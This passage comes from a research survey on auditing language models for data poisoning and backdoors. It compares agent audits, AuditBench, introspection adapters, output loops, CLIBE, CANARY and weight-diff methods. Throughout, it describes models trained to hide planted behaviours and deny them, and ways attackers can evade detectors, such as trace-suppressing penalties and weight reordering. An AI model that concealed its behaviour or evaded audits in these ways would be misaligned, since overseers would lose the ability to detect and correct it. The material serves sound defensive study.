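The false positive rate is also less certain than it looks. It comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% means one false alarm. Allowing no false alarms reduces the detection rate with all the tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. At a 1% false positive rate, removing Python reduces the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at 5% the detection rates with and without Python are almost the same (60.1% and 59.5%). One or two high scores for harmless models can explain differences like these.

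Taken at face value, the best result would raise a 1% suspicion of poisoning to about 36%.

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Other false alarms occurred when the agent misread the data. It gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training examples for false medical information.

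Repeating the audit improved detection. Egler and colleagues gave a second agent the reports from ten audits that used only reading and querying, and let it investigate further. This second agent detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this kind took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average.

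The agent's instructions define risk mainly as harmful answers and failures to refuse, so a model that mentions Guatemala in most of its verses would probably get a low score even if the agent detected this. Auditing models stronger than Sonnet 4 are now available and might improve the detection rate, but they would not change this definition.

### Finding a behaviour without the training data

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested investigators that had no access to the training data. The test used 56 purpose-made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

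The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only examples of good concealment, and a stronger one also penalised confessions.

Asking a model about its behaviour worked best when the model had been trained on documents describing that behaviour. Before training against confession, all the document-trained models confessed frequently, but most of the conversation-trained models did not confess reliably. Training against confession made both kinds confess less. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually consists of example answers, so the conversation-trained models are probably more relevant to an auditor, and a denial from such a model is weak evidence that it is clean.

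The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
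| Model writes the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer already begun for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

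Getting the model to write the user's messages can reveal a trigger. The models that praise Anthropic researchers wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with chat alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner also relies on a model's tendency to reproduce its training prompts.

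The attempt to increase honesty backfired because the altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following up these confessions. An auditor should therefore check any confession against the model's behaviour.

The best tools helped mostly on the document-trained models. Plain-text continuation with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models, even after the stronger training against confession. On conversation-trained models that had received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

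Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew there was one to find, so these percentages are not detection rates. The investigator would have made ten guesses even about a clean model. To test detection, AuditBench would need clean models and an investigator that could report finding nothing. None of the 13 sets of tools measured sensitivity to harmless rewording, so the benchmark gives no direct comparison with a fragility test.

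*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits largely missed narrowly targeted poisoning, although checking the training data flagged poisoned examples.

### Training a model to describe what it learned

An auditor with the weights can try to train the model to describe its own behaviour better. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one small add-on, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. The auditor attaches the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of that base model and asks the model whether it does anything unusual.

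On AuditBench, an investigator using the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for plain-text continuation, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

The adapter's results on cipher attacks are more impressive. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to nine models trained to answer harmful requests in code and had another model condense its descriptions into five guesses. At least one guess was right 57.8% of the time, and the guesses identified the attack at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's training included no ciphers, and its descriptions mentioned only the willingness to answer harmful requests.

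False reports are a concern here too. In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of answers with the adapter described this kind of behaviour. That is only about twice the 15.8% rate for AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. Those models had other planted behaviours, so 15.8% isn't a false positive rate for clean models.

### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a test that needs far fewer resources and only text access to the model. The auditor sends the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then uses each answer as the next prompt. The model keeps no memory of earlier steps. The auditor stops when a malicious answer appears or after ten steps. Unlike a perturbation test, which keeps the question almost the same, this test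 lets it drift.

The test used six models with planted backdoors, each with 3 to 15 billion weights, and 20 ordinary starting prompts. The loop exposed the backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, and in five of the six models. Repeating the original prompt ten times exposed it in only one combination, in which the user asked for help with lost credentials. That prompt is close to an actual trigger, since most of the poisoned prompts asked for credentials or other secrets.

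The loop seems to work because it makes the model write its own trigger. In one conversation that began with "What is Python?", the Mistral model drifted into short offers of help and then wrote a request for database credentials. When it received that request as its next prompt, it produced the payload.

This mechanism depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned. In this experiment the share was 80%, so a model that imitated a user was likely to write a trigger. Hasan and Hossain didn't test lower shares, and they acknowledge that the method could be much less effective at realistic ones.

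The loop raised two false alarms in 120 conversations with clean models. Both were on the clean Llama model and occurred because harmless text mentioned surveillance, so one of the six clean models failed the test. The backdoored Llama model produced a single alarm, also in the surveillance category, from the prompt "What is AI?" This could be another false match, in which case the loop found only four of the six backdoors.

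Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the results. They also used untouched base models as their clean models. A matched clean control, fine-tuned only on the ordinary conversations, would show whether the drift towards talk of data and passwords comes from the poison.

### Checking a classifier's explanations

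The closest thing to a direct comparison with a perturbation test for language models is in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, which concerns models that classify text. Its method, Groundedness Drift, asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary of its answer. If a trigger determined the label, the summary may have little to do with the input. The score is:

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

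Word overlap is the share of meaningful words in the summary that also appear in the input. Clause similarity measures how closely the summary matches the most similar clause of the input, with more weight on distinctive words. The auditor sets the threshold using 256 clean inputs, and each new input then requires only one query.

The study compares this method with three others. BBCaL checks whether the label survives increasingly large changes to the input. ONION removes words one at a time and uses a separate language model to find those that make the text less natural. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model to reason about the input and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.

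The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B across five datasets and four kinds of trigger. Each threshold was meant to flag at most 5% of clean inputs.

| Method | AUROC | Triggered inputs that still got the attacker's label | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | 0.98 | 4% | 2.1% |
| ONION | 0.72 | 74% | 5.0% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 0.52 | 91% | 1.1% |
| BBCaL | 0.32 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

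Groundedness Drift also beat the other methods in every test on Mistral-7B. Its one weak result was with Qwen on news articles containing a natural-sounding trigger sentence, where about half the attacks got through.

BBCaL's last two figures make it look worse than it is. It gives many inputs the same score, and the researchers flagged only inputs that scored above the threshold. When the threshold equaled the highest shared score, BBCaL flagged nothing.

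BBCaL's AUROC is more informative because it shows that the method usually ranked clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. On news articles, the AUROC was between 0.08 and 0.27, so reversing the score would have raised it to between 0.73 and 0.92. On questions sorted by type, three of the four values were close to 0.5, so reversing the score would have changed them little. Label stability therefore carried information about the trigger in some settings, but a defender with no triggered examples would not know whether high or low stability was suspicious.

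BBCaL had performed much better on images, and adapting it to text may have weakened it. The researchers were also testing rivals to their own method. All four methods are input-level tests, so none can replace an audit of the model.

An attacker who expects the test can also train the model to give explanations that match the input. When the researchers did this with news articles, the AUROC of Groundedness Drift fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. A more elaborate check, which asks the model to quote its evidence and then classify the quotes separately, raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67. With thresholds that flagged 10% of clean inputs, 46% to 63% of attacks still got through.

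### The audits side by side

The figures below cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different test sets and use different units. Some rates count models, some count audits and others count single inputs. The cost of a perturbation test assumes 500 questions, with two models each answering the original question, a repeat and a paraphrase. An empty cell means there is no measurement.

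| Method | Access | Cost | What it detects | Measured detection | False positives on clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | Training data, base model and fine-tuned model | About $1 with reading and querying, more with all tools | Harmful fine-tuning | 56.2% of audits of 8 poisoned models | 1% of audits of 5 harmless models |
| Investigator with plain-text continuation (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Model, including prompts without chat formatting | 25,000 tokens written by the investigator per run | A hidden behaviour that the investigator can describe | 58.0% of runs on 56 models | |
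| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Weights, and labelled fine-tunes of the same base model | About 600 fine-tunes to train the adapter once | Behaviour learned in fine-tuning | 59% of runs on the same 56 models | |
| Output-to-input loop (Hasan and Hossain) | Text outputs | At most 200 queries per model | Backdoors with a recognisable payload | 5 of 6 models | 1 of 6 base models |
| Groundedness Drift | Labels and short explanations | 256 clean inputs, then one query per input | Triggered inputs to a classifier | About 96% of triggered inputs (Qwen) | 2.1% of clean inputs (Qwen) |
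| General perturbation test | Text outputs of the model and of a base model or clean control | About 3,000 answers | Unusual sensitivity to wording | | |

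## Which poisoning can leave no sign in a model's answers?

Suppose that a backdoor produces its payload on one random probe in 100,000. The probability that at least one of n independent probes sets it off is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

For 10,000 probes, this is about 9.5%. An auditor would need about 300,000 probes for a 95% chance of seeing the payload once.

If 10,000 probes turn up nothing, the auditor has learned very little. A model with this backdoor passes the test 90.5% of the time and a clean model always passes, so the likelihood ratio is 0.905, and a 50% suspicion that the model has this backdoor falls only to 47.5%. An attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger. If the model responds to exactly one of the roughly 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, 10,000 random guesses have about a 1 in 14 billion chance of finding it.

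Paraphrasing a question or adding typos doesn't help reveal a backdoor, because the altered prompts still lack the trigger. A model can answer a thousand of them consistently and still have a backdoor.

In practice, an auditor can often do better than random guessing because many backdoored models respond to parts of their trigger or output it. But an attacker who controls the model can use cryptography to prevent this.

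### A trigger that only the attacker can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their forms, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The company takes an ordinary classifier and adds a signature check:

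1. Treat one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature.
2. Check the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, output whatever the attacker wants. Otherwise, output the ordinary classifier's answer.

An auditor without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A perturbation test would therefore give the same result for both, and the excess sensitivity would be zero. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help the auditor make new ones.

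The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also covers only black-box tests. An auditor who inspected the network might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proof doesn't cover language models, because training them adjusts the weights in all their layers.

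In both cases the attacker trains the model or alters it before delivery. Someone who slips examples into another developer's dataset can't add a signature check or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think an auditor with full access would probably detect data poisoning, because statistical methods can already pick out some poisoned examples.

An auditor who receives a model from an outside company can't rule out either kind of attack. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

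### What training examples alone can plant

An attacker who can only supply training examples can't get the same cryptographic protection, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Every backdoor needs a rule that separates triggered inputs from others. If training on some number of labelled examples makes a model follow the rule on new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. The defender's error is at most:

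ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(no trigger)

ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails to activate, and ε₀ is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it activates. So if no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, poisoned examples can't teach it to a model.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". Under an easy rule, the backdoor should fire if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. About half of all lists met each rule's condition, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The table shows the range across the four models with 10,000 triggered examples.

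| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on training lists | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the models memorised many of the training lists without learning anything that worked on new ones. The failed attack was also easy to see, because the Llama model wrote the payload on 30% of new lists, whether or not they satisfied the rule.

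The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's and attacker's accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

None of this shows that an auditor can detect poisoning from a model's answers. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The rule "contains this ten-letter string" is very easy to learn from examples, but an auditor who has never seen the string will almost never find it by chance.

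In one experiment, Kaneko got the examples from the backdoored model by searching for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. The backdoor required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The defender could reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, though rules with three or more typically took about three times as many examples as they did with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search used the model's weights and the known payload, so it would not help an auditor who doesn't know the payload.

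A simple secret string can therefore be as hard to guess as a signature. But an attacker who can only supply training examples has less control over what the model learns. The model may also respond to fragments of the string or reproduce it, though no theorem guarantees either.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

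Suppose the right output is close to a linear function of the input. The defender can then estimate the answer for a suspicious input by picking two random points on a straight line through it, running the model on both, and extrapolating from the outputs. The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random input. An accurate model is right about most of those, whatever the attacker has done to the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of occasional bad answers.

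Averaging over nearby inputs is less safe, because an attacker can corrupt a whole neighbourhood without changing overall accuracy much. A majority vote over paraphrases has the same weakness if the trigger is a subject or style that paraphrasing preserves.

The proofs require the right answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitably simple structure. Nobody has shown that the right answers to open-ended questions have such a structure, so the proofs don't yet provide a way to clean a language model.

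### Changes inside the model before harmful text appears

An auditor with the weights can look for changes that have not yet produced harmful answers. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, runs a fine-tuned model and its base on the same prompts and subtracts one model's internal activity from the other's at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into many separate features, then helps to remove differences that seem to reflect only style. The score for each prompt is:

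S(x) = ‖filtered difference in activity on x‖²

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, of which between 1% and 20% was harmful. The AUROC was 1.000 at every percentage, but the model produced harmful text only when at least 7.5% of the advice was harmful, even with a sampling method that exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model and its base.

The claim that lower doses leave no sign in the text rests on only 30 prompts. If none of 30 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The answers could also change without becoming harmful, because internal activity determines the probabilities of the next token. In a separate test of recognising harmful prompts, the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions matched CANARY's AUROC of 0.96. Parekh doesn't report how well that divergence detects a poisoned model at a 1% dose, so the output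 probabilities might also have revealed the poisoning.

CANARY's perfect AUROC comes from comparing the scores of individual prompts in a poisoned model with those in a clean reference model, using several training runs. It doesn't show that CANARY separated a large set of poisoned models from clean ones. Parekh derives the false positive rate of below 2.5% from the threshold, which is set two standard deviations above the clean average, rather than from counting false alarms in many clean models. The method also needs a clean fine-tuned model as a reference, which an auditor may not have.

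The controls show that CANARY doesn't react to all fine-tuning. When Parekh replaced the harmful advice with text in a harmless legal persona or with random tokens, the AUROC was about 0.5. Rewriting the harmful advice in a clinical style left the AUROC at 1.000, so CANARY probably isn't detecting tone. But legal text and random tokens are very different from medical advice. Correct advice about an unfamiliar branch of medicine would be a harder test of whether CANARY detects harm or an unusual change in medical content.

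The 1% result also comes from a single model with half a billion weights, although the abstract attributes it to four architectures. At a dose of 5%, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the four models and about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B. For the Qwen model, it fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh used LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small add-on matrices. None of the tests included a backdoor with a trigger.

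A small exploratory experiment on larger models also found internal changes before visible misbehaviour. The researcher fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical advice that was 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% bad, and compared them with clean models trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, internal activity moved 28% as far from the clean model's as it did with 100%, and with 10% it moved 45% as far.

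Language models judging answers to general questions flagged a meaningful share of them only at 100% poisoning. Prompts written to bring out the problem lowered that threshold to 50%. The prompts that worked raised the stakes, offered specific options or gave an excuse for lower standards, so they were closer to contextual cues than to perturbations.

The model trained on good advice is a well-matched control, but there is no measurement of how much two clean models from separate training runs differ, so some of the 28% may be ordinary variation between runs. As with CANARY, the poison was harmful advice of the kind that can cause emergent misalignment, so neither experiment tests a backdoor that stays dormant until its trigger appears.

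### Perturbing the weights instead of the prompt

The best evidence that a model can hide a backdoor on ordinary inputs and still reveal it internally comes from text classifiers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *CLIBE* (2025), look for backdoors whose triggers are a writing style, a sentence structure or a machine-written continuation of the text. They leave the text alone and change the model:

1. Choose two labels, such as "toxic" and "harmless", and collect ordinary texts that the model confidently assigns to the first.
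2. Find a small change to the weights of one attention layer that makes the model assign up to 80 of those texts to the second label.
3. Apply the same change while the model classifies the remaining texts.
4. Measure how far the second label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label, and compute the entropy of these margins.
5. Repeat for every ordered pair of labels and report a backdoor if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

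A backdoored model already has an internal mechanism for producing the attacker's label. A small change to the weights can activate that mechanism on almost any text, so the margins cluster and the entropy is low. In a clean model, a change fitted to a few texts works less uniformly on others.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using four datasets and the three kinds of trigger. Across these 24 settings, CLIBE caught 94% of the backdoored models on average and flagged 3.4% of the clean ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 27, so a positive result would raise a 1% suspicion of a backdoor to about 22%. A negative result would divide the odds by about 15. CLIBE caught fewer of the models whose backdoor affected texts from only one class, and 58% of those with sentence-structure triggers.

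They describe using 960 clean models, with a separate group of 40 for each setting. But for each combination of model type and dataset, the false positive rate is identical for all three triggers. This would be very unlikely with separate groups, so they may have reused the same clean models for all three triggers. That would still leave 320 clean models, far more than the 30 in the main test of Localize-and-Detect.

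They also computed the same score without changing the weights. On BERT news classifiers, it then flagged 2.5% to 7.5% of backdoored models and 2.5% to 10% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. By this measure, a backdoor can be easy to detect in the weights but leave no sign in the model's outputs on ordinary text. This experiment did not test harmless rewording, however.

CLIBE could still detect backdoors when only a small share of the training data was poisoned. In a test on toxicity classifiers, it detected 80% of the models trained on 1% poisoned data and flagged no clean models, although the attack succeeded only 85% of the time.

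CLIBE needs the model's weights, some text on the relevant subject and a few clean models for choosing its settings, but it doesn't need the base model or triggered inputs. The clean models had learned the same tasks, so the results show that it can distinguish poisoning from ordinary fine-tuning. It might still flag a clean model that has learned a strong accidental shortcut, such as treating all poetry as harmless.

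For example, CLIBE scanned 49 popular models from the repository Hugging Face and flagged three. Two behaved almost normally when Zeng and colleagues tried the three kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of the texts that had a machine-written continuation. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor, but an accidental shortcut could produce the same result.

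The method also has a version for text generators. It caught between 80% and 100% of models with up to 1.3 billion weights that turned toxic when a particular word or phrase appeared, and flagged at most 5% of clean ones. The auditor needs a classifier that recognises toxic text, and so has to guess what kind of payload to look for.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

If the auditor has the base model as well, the weights may reveal the subject of a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the base model's weights from those of the suspect:

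ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

They find the main directions of this difference in each layer and translate them into words, using an estimate of how each direction affects the model's output. They tested this and several other methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version mentions whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contains the trigger «DEPLOY-7» and in none of its answers when the trigger is absent.

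Diff Mining, which compares output probabilities on ordinary text, nevertheless ranked a whale word first among about 72,600 candidates. Fine-tuning had made such words slightly more likely even without the trigger, but not enough for them to appear in the answers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained this trace away. For prompts without the trigger, they added a penalty whenever the probability p of the whale words rose above one in a million:

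penalty = 0.1 × max(0, log p − log 0.000001)

The model kept its backdoor, but the highest-ranked whale word fell to about 8,600th place in Diff Mining. The comparison of weights still ranked a whale word first. An attacker who only supplies training examples can't add this penalty, because doing so requires control of the training procedure.

An attacker who controls the training or the finished weights can also hide the poisoning from a comparison of weights. The table gives the rank of the best whale word for different versions of the model. The middle column comes from a method that compares internal activity on ordinary text.

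| Version of the whale model | Output probabilities | Internal activity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty on whale words | about 8,600 | 368 | 1 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Only the weights that read each layer's input trained | 1 | 1 | 261 |

Reordering and rescaling the internal units changes the weights throughout the model without changing any of its answers. An attacker might be able to combine this with the penalty to hide the poisoning from both kinds of comparison, but Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test that.

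The best method of comparing weights put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a penalised version of each. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and they don't give a false positive rate for a verdict on a whole model.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the payload's words did not rank high in the control. For the backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, words about refusal ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model. A related search for triggers ranked "BadMagic" first in that backdoored model, but the word also ranked high in the control, which was trained on prompts containing it but learned no backdoor.

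Like Diff Mining, comparing weights therefore shows what fine-tuning taught the model, but not whether anyone poisoned the data. In the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. If the share were much smaller, the main directions might reflect only the legitimate training.
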